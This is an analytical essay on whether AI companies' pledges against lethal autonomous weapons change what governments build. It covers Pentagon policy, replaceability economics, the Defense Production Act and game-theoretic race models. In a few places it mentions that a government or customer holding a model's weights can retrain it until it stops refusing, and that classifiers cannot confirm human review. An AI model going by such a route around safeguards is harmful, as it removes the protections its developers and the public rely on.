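# Will governments build lethal autonomous weapons whatever AI companies promise? The incentive arguments and the evidence

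## Autonomous weapons, safety commitments and the two arguments

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries want such weapons because they react quickly, spare soldiers' lives, and need no pilot, so they keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Diplomats at the United Nations have debated limits on them for more than a decade. Some companies whose software could be used in these weapons have promised to keep it out of them.

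People disagree about whether AI companies' promises change what governments build. One argument is that they change little, because a government with a large budget can hire the expertise or buy from another firm. The usual reply is that safety constraints burden a military so little that it has its own reasons to adopt them. Both arguments depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon and exactly what a company has promised, but people often make them without specifying either.

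### From remote control to full autonomy

Kmentt (2025), who heads the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry, writes in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that states have no agreed definition of these weapons. But according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the US Department of Defense, the Red Cross and the campaigning group Human Rights Watch all use some version of the definition above. States disagree mostly about how much human control is enough. Awkwardly, the shared definition also covers ordinary systems that armed forces have owned for decades.

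| Arrangement | What a person does | What the weapon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steers it onto a target through a camera | Little beyond staying in the air | A first-person-view attack drone |
| Terminal guidance | Chooses the target, then lets go | Flies the last stretch to that target | The Javelin anti-tank missile |
| Human supervision | Watches, and can stop it | Detects, selects and fires | The Phalanx gun, which shoots at missiles approaching a ship |
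| Full autonomy | Launches it towards an area | Searches, selects and strikes | Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and dives on it |

Weapons in the bottom two rows, unlike those in the top two, select their own targets. Human approval and human supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under human approval, where someone must authorise each attack beforehand, the weapon does not fire. Under human supervision the attack goes ahead, so a distracted supervisor has in effect consented to it.

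### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". This includes weapons under human supervision, because they fire by themselves even though an operator can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to use only against individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. This category includes terminal guidance.

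The central rule is that designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department deliberately left "appropriate" undefined; the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed its chance to clear up the ambiguity. But the phrase had become central to the American position at the UN, according to the think tank CNAS (2023), so changing it would have sent a signal to other governments.

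The Department of Defense's rule requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need training and an interface they can understand, and lawyers must review the system. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar panel must approve them again before fielding.

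The rule does not require a person to approve each attack, or even to watch it. A commander can exercise the human judgment earlier, when deciding where to launch the weapon, how long it will operate and what sort of target it will attack. The department also does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people at the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were off limits, while advocacy groups seemed to suspect it had a secret stockpile of them.

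The directive also has gaps. Supervised weapons don't need senior review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by firing at objects, not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It therefore doesn't cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

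The 2023 wording may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, due by early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

### How a nearly autonomous weapon escapes a ban

Suppose a legislature banned autonomous weapons and borrowed the Pentagon's categories to do it. Quite a lot would get through.

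One reason is that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes the word "intended", so it depends on how the military means to use the weapon, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do. A drone whose software could find and strike tanks unaided can pass as semi-autonomous if the military intends it only for tanks that an operator has picked out and gives it no mode intended for anything else. The only difference between this drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting and a page in the manual. Commanders would need fresh approval before using the drone autonomously, but that is a limit in policy, and the hardware would be the same.

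Some homing missiles are already on this boundary. They lock on to a target after launch, and the Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fires the same missile at a patch of sea where nobody has identified the ships, the missile selects the target.

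"Specific target groups" is a broader term. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The commander chose those tanks, but the software has to identify them, and the commander might not be accountable for a mistake.

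Software can search the imagery, rank the targets, match a weapon to each and leave a person to press "approve". If that person has ten seconds and no other source of information, the approval adds very little. A ban on autonomous weapons would still not cover this system, because a person approves each attack. Tan notes that in the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires, which makes any definition based only on the weapon harder to defend.

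The promise "we do not allow fully autonomous weapons" is therefore narrower than it may seem. It can be sincere and still permit nearly everything short of the final decision to use force.

### What a company can promise

Company commitments come in four forms, and they fail in different ways.

The best-known public pledge dates from July 2018, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, gathered signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals. The signatories included Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Conn (2018) explained in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that this meant weapons that identify, target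 and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition excluded the drones then in use, which humans controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. It is unclear whether it covers the Harpy, which attacks radars but could also kill their crews. The announcement described no monitoring and no penalty for breaking the pledge. The signatories also called on governments to pass laws against these weapons, so they do not seem to have thought that abstaining would be enough.

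A usage policy is the set of rules a company publishes for everyone who uses its product. The company enforces it by looking for violations and closing accounts, and can rewrite it at any time.

A contract term binds the customer, and a court can enforce it, but only if the customer agrees to it. The Pentagon has moved towards requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*; it retaliated when the AI company Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give up its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

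Finally, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, which requires no signed agreement. But the model has only the text and images it receives, and a request to rank the vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether an officer will check the ranking or a missile will act on it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* relays a similar worry about classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, from a source who told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. A customer who holds a copy of the model's parameters can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

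Transformer reports that the companies object to lethal autonomous weapons only because they think the weapons are not ready. A commitment made on those grounds would end once they judged the weapons ready.

All four forms are promises by a firm about its own conduct or product. A weapon constraint, by contrast, is a limit on the weapon or its use, such as human approval, testing before fielding, or bounds on area, time and target type. Either can exist without the other, since a firm can keep its pledge while a competitor builds the weapon with no constraints, and a military can impose strict testing that no supplier asked for.

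The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, sets safety requirements for military AI but restricts companies' ability to enforce their own commitments. One paragraph requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor the system and take corrective action. The same paragraph tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

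### The two arguments

The argument that promises change little can go by the name of the substitution argument:

1. Some governments want lethal autonomous weapons and have the money to pay for them.
2. Many firms and engineers have the skills to build the software, and anyone can download open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters.
3. When one supplier refuses, such a government can therefore find another, or hire its own engineers, at a price that is small next to its budget.
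4. So a company commitment changes who does the work, and little else.

An essay in Time made an early version of the case in 2017, after more than 100 heads of AI and robotics firms had signed an open letter about killer robots. It argued that companies could not easily band together to stop progress because "it only takes one company to break ...". But the essay was about halting AI research in general, which is much harder than declining one kind of military work. The case depends mostly on premise 3, and the White House memorandum contains evidence for and against it. The memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several vendors and to use special hiring and pay authorities for technical staff, which should make substitution easier. But its complaint about "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" suggests that substitution had not been easy so far.

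The reply, the cheap-constraints argument, runs like this:

1. A weapon that hits the wrong target, or that its commander cannot call off, is worth less to the military that owns it.
2. Constraints such as human approval, testing and bounds on area and time make those failures rarer.
3. They cost little money and time, and a military that accepts them gives up little to a rival that does not.
4. So a government has reason to adopt them for its own sake, whatever any company has promised.

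Directive 3000.09 is some evidence for the first two premises, since the Pentagon wrote the testing rules for itself. People disagree about the third. Kmentt, who wants a treaty, writes that the military advantage of systems beyond human judgment and control "remains unclear at best", but also reports that many states hesitate to accept rules that their competitors might ignore. Whether the third premise holds probably depends on the constraint. Testing takes time before a war, while human approval requires a working radio link during the fighting, and jamming in Ukraine persuaded the official in War on the Rocks that militaries need AI-enabled weapons.

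The two arguments barely contradict each other. In both, the company's promise makes no difference, either because the government gets around it or because the government would have behaved well anyway. The cheap-constraints argument does conflict with a further conclusion that people often draw from substitution, which is that the weapons will arrive without limits. But it supports company commitments only if we add the premise that a government will meet a supplier's condition when doing so costs less than replacing the supplier. The White House memorandum makes that premise doubtful. A government can be willing to keep a person in charge of each attack and still refuse to let a contractor insist on it, because it cares who decides.

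### What "regardless" could mean

The claim that governments will build autonomous weapons regardless of what companies promise combines three claims, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

The claim may mean that commitments do not change whether the weapons get built. This version is the easiest to test, because a programme that went ahead after a supplier withdrew supports it, while one that ended because no one could be found to do the work counts against it.

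The claim that governments will build autonomous weapons whatever AI companies promise may mean that commitments do not change when the weapons get built. A programme's survival after a refusal does not show whether this is true, because the refusal could have delayed it by two weeks or by three years. Testing the claim requires an estimate of the schedule without the refusal, which is usually guesswork. Delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a treaty or better testing. It is the main aim of companies that object because the technology is not ready yet.

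Or it may mean that commitments do not change how safely the weapons get built. The relevant evidence is what testing the weapons went through, whether a person approves each attack, and how often they hit the wrong thing. The substitution argument supports this claim least, since premise 3 is only that the government will find another supplier, not that the supplier will be equally careful. Commitments could even make the weapons less safe. If the firm that refuses would also have tested most thoroughly, the government may get the same weapon on nearly the same date from people who check it less.

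## The argument that governments can hire the expertise they need

The substitution argument assumes that a government can easily replace a supplier or worker who refuses, but that depends on how many others could do the work. Thousands of engineers could probably write software for a weapon, while only a few companies own the most capable AI models. The argument can therefore hold for engineers without holding for companies.

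Some of the argument's best-known advocates sell military software. Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, whose programs help armed forces select targets and plan missions. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) wrote that America's adversaries "will proceed" with military AI without stopping to debate its merits. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto based on a book Karp co-wrote. According to Al Majalla's *The philosopher king of Palantir*, one of the points is that somebody will build AI weapons anyway, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose. A columnist in The Washington Times (2018) called that year's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons "a bit naive", partly because Chinese companies weren't joining.

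These are mostly claims about rivals abroad, and a Chinese engineer who works for the Chinese military does not help staff an American programme. Karp seems to think that refusals at home do some damage. He complains in the essay that many Silicon Valley engineers will write software to place advertisements but not software for the Marines, and warns that hesitation "will be punished". He would have less reason to complain if the Pentagon could easily replace those engineers. Palantir's own history is better evidence that one company can replace another within the same country. It took on the Pentagon's Project Maven after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*.

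### Ten thousand engineers

Suppose that 10,000 people have the skills to write targeting software and 80% of them would refuse at any salary, leaving 2,000. A programme needs 300 people and pays each an extra $200,000 a year to recruit them, which adds $60 million a year to its costs. If the government's annual budget for such weapons is $10 billion, the refusals cost it 0.6% of that budget.

The numbers are invented, but varying them shows how much refusal the programme could withstand. It would run short of people only if more than 97% of the 10,000 refused. If 80% refused, which campaigners would regard as an extraordinary success, the programme would still have more than six candidates for every post. Even paying each recruit a premium of $1 million would use only 3% of the budget.

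Economists would describe this with elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to a change in price. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), a post from a careers-advice charity, uses the standard model of supply and demand to find that one more person willing to work in an industry adds between zero and one jobs. The same model implies that a refusal raises wages slightly, which attracts some other workers and leads employers to hire slightly fewer people. Each refusal reduces employment by *d*/(*s* + *d*) of a job, where *d* is the elasticity of employers' demand and *s* is the elasticity of workers' supply. If a 1% rise in wages makes employers cut hiring by 0.1% and brings in 0.9% more workers, ten refusals reduce employment by one job. A government that considers a weapon vital will hardly shrink the team because engineers have become more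 expensive, so *d* is small and refusals mostly raise the wage bill.

The model assumes many employers and many similar workers. For very specialised jobs, 80,000 Hours thinks one person's decision may change the number employed by close to one. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms hire every qualified applicant they can find, so a refusal leaves them one person short. A commenter on Kuhn's post objected that if fewer good people applied, such a firm would eventually lower its standards and fill the post with someone less able.

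There is some evidence that markets for unpopular work behave like the example. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, collected ratings of how immoral different industries seemed and compared them with Swiss pay records. Industries rated more immoral paid more, even after the researchers adjusted for many differences between workers and jobs. Pay records can't show that the immorality caused the premium, so the researchers also set up laboratory markets in which participants named the lowest wage they would accept for a task. When the task involved making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause, wages were persistently higher, and the participants least bothered by acting immorally got more of the jobs. Reluctance raised wages, but at the higher wages somebody took the work. None of the experiments involved weapons or skills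 that take ten years to learn.

Hiring replacements also takes time, even at higher pay. If 60 of the 300 resign and the programme can recruit and train ten a month, it needs six months to get back to full strength, and longer if the 60 were the ones who understood the code. When plenty of other people can do the job, a refusal normally delays the programme and raises its cost but doesn't stop it.

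### Three companies that all refuse

Suppose instead that the programme needs a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time), and that the only three firms that own one all refuse.

The 2,000 willing engineers are not much help now, because they can't bring a model with them. The programme could hire them to train a new one, but it would also need vast numbers of chips and the know-how that the three firms have built up over years, and $60 million would pay for little of that. By the time it finished, the three firms would probably have a better model.

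In the first version of the example, the government could count on hiring enough people because so many were deciding separately. If each of 10,000 people has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that fewer than 300 accept is practically zero. With only three firms, all three refuse about 51% of the time if each has an 80% chance of refusing, and about 86% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

But firms watch each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in February 2026 supporting Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and argued that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

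That is true if each firm would like to refuse and is only afraid of being the one that loses business, but not if a firm would rather sell whatever the others do. If such a firm knows that its two competitors have refused, selling becomes more attractive, because it would be the only supplier and could charge more. A binding agreement would solve this problem, but an agreement between competitors not to sell to a customer might break antitrust law.

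So the conclusion is weaker than it was with 10,000 engineers. The government gets its model if any one of the three firms agrees to supply it. If all three refuse, the government has to do without a frontier model or force a firm to hand one over.

### Does a weapon need a frontier model?

Many autonomous weapons probably do not need a frontier model. A narrow model, which does a single task such as recognising vehicles in video, can run on a small processor inside a drone. A frontier model runs in a data centre, so a drone that depended on it would need a radio link, and militaries make drones autonomous largely so that they can work without one.

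A government may not need a seller for the rest of the software either. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) lists civilian projects that militaries have adopted because anyone can download them. ROS, a set of software tools for building robots, now has a military version. Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight controller, in drones that dive onto their targets and explode. The American and Chinese militaries both reportedly use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models. Developers can't turn away a military that downloads their software without contacting them. But Betaflight keeps a drone in the air and does not choose what it attacks, so these examples are better evidence that governments can get flight software this way than that they can get targeting software.

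The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge, raised a different difficulty in a 2020 post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. It argued that the gap between a weapon that kills effectively and one that can follow the laws of war may be wider than in any other use of AI. If so, a narrow model may be enough to find a tank in open country but far from enough to tell a fighter from a farmer. A government without access to frontier models could still build the weapon, but it might build a cruder one. Frontier models might also have helped it sort intelligence and rank targets before a launch, or write the weapon's code with fewer engineers.

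### Turning civilian skill into weapons

Good civilian software needs further development before it can serve as a weapon. In *The Role of Civilian Innovation*, Verbruggen (2019) applied theories of technology transfer and concluded that AI does not move easily from civilian to military use. The paper notes that some people cite civilian progress in AI as a reason to ban autonomous weapons urgently, while others cite it as a reason why a ban would be impractical. Both groups assume that the transfer is easy.

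Civilian and defence companies do business differently and have few social ties, and many civilian engineers don't want to work with the military. Militaries must also adapt the civilian technology they do get to their own standards, and develop uses that have no civilian equivalent. According to the paper, as quoted in Utrecht University's summary, one can't take a finished program, "change the names of a few variables and add a machine gun to it". Models learn from labelled examples, but examples from war are hard to collect and may not resemble the next battle.

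How hard it is for governments to get the expertise they need depends on the country. In Israel, where military service is compulsory, 90% of tech workers are veterans, so engineers and officers already understand each other. In China, the boundary between public and private organisations is blurred. Researchers have mostly studied the United States, where the obstacles may be unusually large.

Verbruggen's 2019 paper came out before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Ukrainian soldiers have since turned commercial drones into weapons very quickly. A country fighting for survival will accept equipment that a peacetime procurement office would reject, and it collects new battlefield footage every day. The obstacles the paper describes are therefore probably real but smaller in wartime. The paper also doesn't measure how much time or money they add.

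Verbruggen's paper makes it look harder to replace the companies that refuse, but if civilian software needs so much reworking, the military also loses less when a civilian firm withdraws. It would struggle to replace the people who do the reworking, who know both machine learning and weapons. Many of them already work for defence contractors, which have seldom promised to stay out of autonomous weapons.

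### Hiring rules and procurement

In the example the government paid each engineer $200,000 extra, which real governments often can't do. Civil-service pay scales in the United States cap most salaries far below what a leading AI company offers. The White House's order that agencies use special pay authorities suggests that ordinary pay was not attracting enough technical staff. Contractors can pay more, but they then have to recruit the engineers, and the government also pays for their profit.

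Secret work also requires a security clearance, which can take months and in the United States is normally open only to citizens. Suppose that half of the 2,000 willing engineers could get one, and that 30% of those would change jobs in a given year. That leaves 300, exactly enough to fill the programme's posts. If a competing programme hired 50 of them, 50 posts would stay empty. An 80% refusal rate, which on its own left more than enough engineers, can therefore cause a shortage when other limits also reduce the supply.

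Procurement bureaucracy also makes it harder for governments to hire expertise. According to Utrecht University, governments don't spend enough to make working through it worthwhile for many companies. These companies stay away even though they have no moral objection. This leaves fewer potential suppliers than there seem to be, which gives a company that refuses some leverage, but only until the government fixes the shortage, which it can do by changing its own rules.

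### Compulsion

A government that finds no willing seller may be able to force a company to sell. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed many times. It lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The government still pays for the order, but a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime.

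The Defense Production Act is easier to apply to steel than to software. Its regulations let a firm reject an order for something it does not supply. An AI company could argue that a model without safeguards is a product it has never sold, and the government could answer that it is the same model with a few restrictions removed. It is unclear who would win. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026, which shows at least that officials took the option seriously.

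Nationalising AI companies would go further than hiring experts. Fortune (2026) reported Karp's warning that the companies will cause their own nationalisation if they take away people's jobs and also fight the military.

A government can more easily force a company to hand over an existing model than to develop a better one. With a copy of the model's parameters, it could run the model on its own computers and train away the refusals without the company's cooperation. Forcing a research team to do good work on the next version would be much harder, because the staff could resign or work slowly. The copy would also become outdated as other firms released better models. In addition, a government can only compel companies within its jurisdiction. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would have to buy from abroad or use open-weight models.

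For the United States, though, compulsion removes much of the protection that the three-firm example seemed to offer. Even if all three firms refuse together, the government needs to coerce only one.

### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Engineers deciding whether to take a job face a moral version of the same argument. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, made it to an audience in Sydney in 2022. He suggested that there was no moral high ground in refusing to work on autonomous weapons, because the alternative was "less principled people" working on them (Scott-Stevenson, 2022). Luckey also promised that a person would always be directly responsible for any life-or-death decision by Anduril's software, but predicted wars with too many robots for people to pilot each one. Scott-Stevenson found the promise and the prediction hard to reconcile. They are compatible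 if one commander can be responsible for a whole swarm, but that is a much weaker promise than human approval of each attack.

Philosophers were debating this kind of argument long before anyone built autonomous weapons. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagines George, a chemist who badly needs work and opposes chemical warfare. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a chemical weapons laboratory and points out that if he refuses, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, will normally say that George should accept. Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. Anyone who accepts that objection can conclude that George may refuse, even if the laboratory's output stays the same.

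Glover (1975) took the consequentialist side and considered the argument very hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts mainly by their results. On Glover's view, an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But people are often mistaken about whether their acts make a difference. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes Glover's example of 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but each bandit has taken a whole lunch. Refusals may add up in the same way. If 60 resignations delay a weapon by six months, each person who resigned can claim about three days of the delay, even though none of them could have identified their share.

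80,000 Hours once used the replaceability argument as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, and later apologised for making it sound simpler than it is. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and that the person it does find will usually be worse at the job. Even if replacement cancels half the harm an employee would do, the other half is still a lot. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences also forbid shooting a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

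A less capable replacement may deliver the weapon late, which is what the person who refused wanted, or may deliver one that hits the wrong people. Luckey worries more about the replacement's scruples than their ability. In their second experiment, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs, so that refusing could not reduce the harm, and let workers pay to make their own work less harmful. Morally motivated participants still tended to avoid the immoral jobs, though someone who cared only about results should have taken one and reduced the damage. But the people who did take immoral jobs paid to reduce the harm more often than people in a matching set of good jobs paid to increase the benefit. The researchers had not expected this and offered only tentative explanations, one being that higher wages made people more generous. This is thin evidence about weapons laboratories, but it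 suggests that a person who accepts a job others find repugnant won't necessarily do it more ruthlessly.

Refusal can also delay autonomous weapons. One commenter on the Future of Life Institute's post thought that efforts against them were "just delaying the inevitable", since universities and delivery companies develop much the same navigation software, but added that the delay was still very worthwhile. The post's author agreed that determined people would eventually get such weapons, but replied that amateurs building a few would be far less dangerous than major powers racing to build them openly. On that view, delay is useful because governments might agree on limits before the race starts. Without any prospect of an agreement or better testing, a six-month delay would only postpone the weapons by about six months.

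The remaining reply is that refusals set norms. Williams doubted that George's refusal could do this, because it was not public enough to influence anyone and his colleagues had probably already made up their minds. Glover was more hopeful about what the lecture notes call spirals, in which one act changes what others do and the effects grow. A company's decision is much more public than George's, since its competitors and customers read about it within hours. One refusal may not change much among 10,000 engineers, because the 300 posts will probably fill anyway, but among three firms the first refusal could decide whether the second holds out or signs the contract.

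## The argument that safety constraints are cheap

A government that can replace any supplier still has to decide how careful to be with the weapon. The cheap-constraints argument is that it will be careful even if no company urges it to be, because the army that owns a weapon is often the first to suffer when it goes wrong.

### Why armies want weapons they can control

American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles, killed friendly aircrew in 2003. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, cited these accidents in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Even commanders who don't care about the laws of war have reasons to want fewer such accidents. A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes ammunition and may kill the commander's own troops, and one that keeps attacking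 after a ceasefire could restart the war. Soldiers also avoid equipment they don't trust, so they may not use a drone that nobody can call off.

Armies already accept slower fire to keep control. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, described in a 2017 post how a request for artillery fire first goes to a fire direction centre. Staff there check whether the shells would endanger civilians or friendly troops before the gun crews get their orders. Bogosian, who had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army, concluded that no machines would face stricter demands for safety and reliability than those built to kill. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) also writes that militaries have strong institutional reasons to field robust systems. They often buy equipment that is heavier or harder to use than civilian versions because it survives rougher conditions.

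Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control of attacks, although official policy does not require it. But he added that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield". An army that would otherwise be happy to keep a constraint might drop it if its enemy fought without one.

### Two armies and one constraint

Suppose two rival armies, North and South, each decide whether to require human approval for every attack by their drones. The constraint saves an army *s* = 4 in avoided accidents and costs *c* = 1 in money and staff time. These numbers are invented. If only one army adopts the constraint, its drones react more slowly than the enemy's, so it suffers a competitive loss of *d* and the other army gains *d*. If neither adopts it, both get 0.

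| Payoff to North | South adopts | South does not |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts | *s* − *c* | *s* − *c* − *d* |
| North does not | *d* | 0 |

If South adopts, North gets *s* − *c* by adopting and *d* by not adopting. If South doesn't adopt, North gets *s* − *c* − *d* by adopting and 0 by not adopting. In both cases North does better by adopting when *s* − *c* is larger than *d*, so it doesn't need to guess what South will do, and the same is true for South.

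With *d* = 2, the payoffs are:

| | South adopts | South does not |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts | North 3, South 3 | North 1, South 2 |
| North does not | North 2, South 1 | North 0, South 0 |

By adopting the constraint, North gets 3 instead of 2 if South also adopts it, and 1 instead of 0 if South doesn't. Both armies therefore adopt it, with no need for a treaty or a principled supplier. The argument that safety constraints are cheap assumes that real armies face payoffs like these.

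With *d* = 9, it fails:

| | South adopts | South does not |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts | North 3, South 3 | North −6, South 9 |
| North does not | North 9, South −6 | North 0, South 0 |

Now North and South each do better without the constraint, whatever the other does. Both end up with 0, although each would have gained 3 if both had adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

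The direct price was 1 in both games, so it can't explain the difference. Even if the constraint were free, neither army would adopt it with *d* = 9, because 4 is still less than 9. With *d* = 0.5, both would adopt it even at a direct price of 3. So even if human approval adds only 1% to the cost of a drone, governments may not require it.

Safety constraints probably put a military at a much greater disadvantage in some missions than in others. A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, so requiring a person to approve each shot could lose the ship. A drone watching a bridge for a supply convoy could wait a minute for approval without losing much, if its radio works.

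In the same example, the leverage a supplier would need to keep the constraint in place depends on *d*. With *d* = 9, dropping the constraint improves an army's payoff by 6, from −6 to 0 if its rival has no constraint and from 3 to 9 if its rival has one. The government would therefore accept a loss of up to 6 to replace a supplier that insisted on human approval. With *d* = 2, the government would have no reason to replace the supplier over the constraint itself, though it might still object to taking orders from a contractor.

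### When each side would adopt if it trusted the other

An army's gain from fighting a constrained rival can differ from the rival's loss, although the two have been equal so far. An army that plans only to defend itself could lose badly to faster drones but gain little from having them. Suppose that adopting the constraint alone brings a loss of 5, while dropping it against a constrained rival brings a gain of only 2.

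| | South adopts | South does not |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts | North 3, South 3 | North −2, South 2 |
| North does not | North 2, South −2 | North 0, South 0 |

North now wants to do whatever South does. If South adopts the constraint, North gets 3 by adopting it and 2 by not adopting it. If South doesn't, North gets −2 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If North thinks South will adopt with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from adopting and 2*p* from not adopting, so adopting is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two armies that would both prefer a world where both adopt the constraint can therefore both reject it if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to adopt.

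A company's promise could matter here even if its government could get around it. If South sees that every likely supplier to North insists on human approval, its confidence might rise from 60% to 70%, enough to change its choice. But South would have to believe that the promise binds North's army, and the White House's order that no company may block or disable military AI gives America's rivals reason to doubt that.

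*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests AI models on strategic scenarios, including one about autonomous weapons. A defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment without knowing what the rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. The benchmark classes this scenario as a prisoner's dilemma, as some real ministers do, but it classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A rule requiring human approval is both a limit on weapons and a safe practice, so the classification does little to show which game applies. That depends on how large the competitive loss from the rule would be, which few people who call the problem a prisoner's dilemma have estimated.

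### What the race models add

Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models of how rivalry erodes safety. Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the thinking people do, so their results apply only partly to weapons.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals that team's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other. If it fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0.

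Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* times the safety level more than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

safety = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

with full safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, safety is 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. With five such teams, it follows 80% of the time. If the two enemies dislike each other half as much, they choose full safety.

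Safety costs no money in this model. Teams skimp on it only because it slows them down, as in the game with *d* = 9. Each team chooses its safety level once, so teams can't watch a rival and respond. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also criticize the model for ignoring why the players invest in the race at all.

The missing responses matter most for the model's oddest result, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because closely matched teams cut safety to stay ahead. Bogosian used this result to reassure a commenter who feared that military secrecy would make coordination on safety harder.

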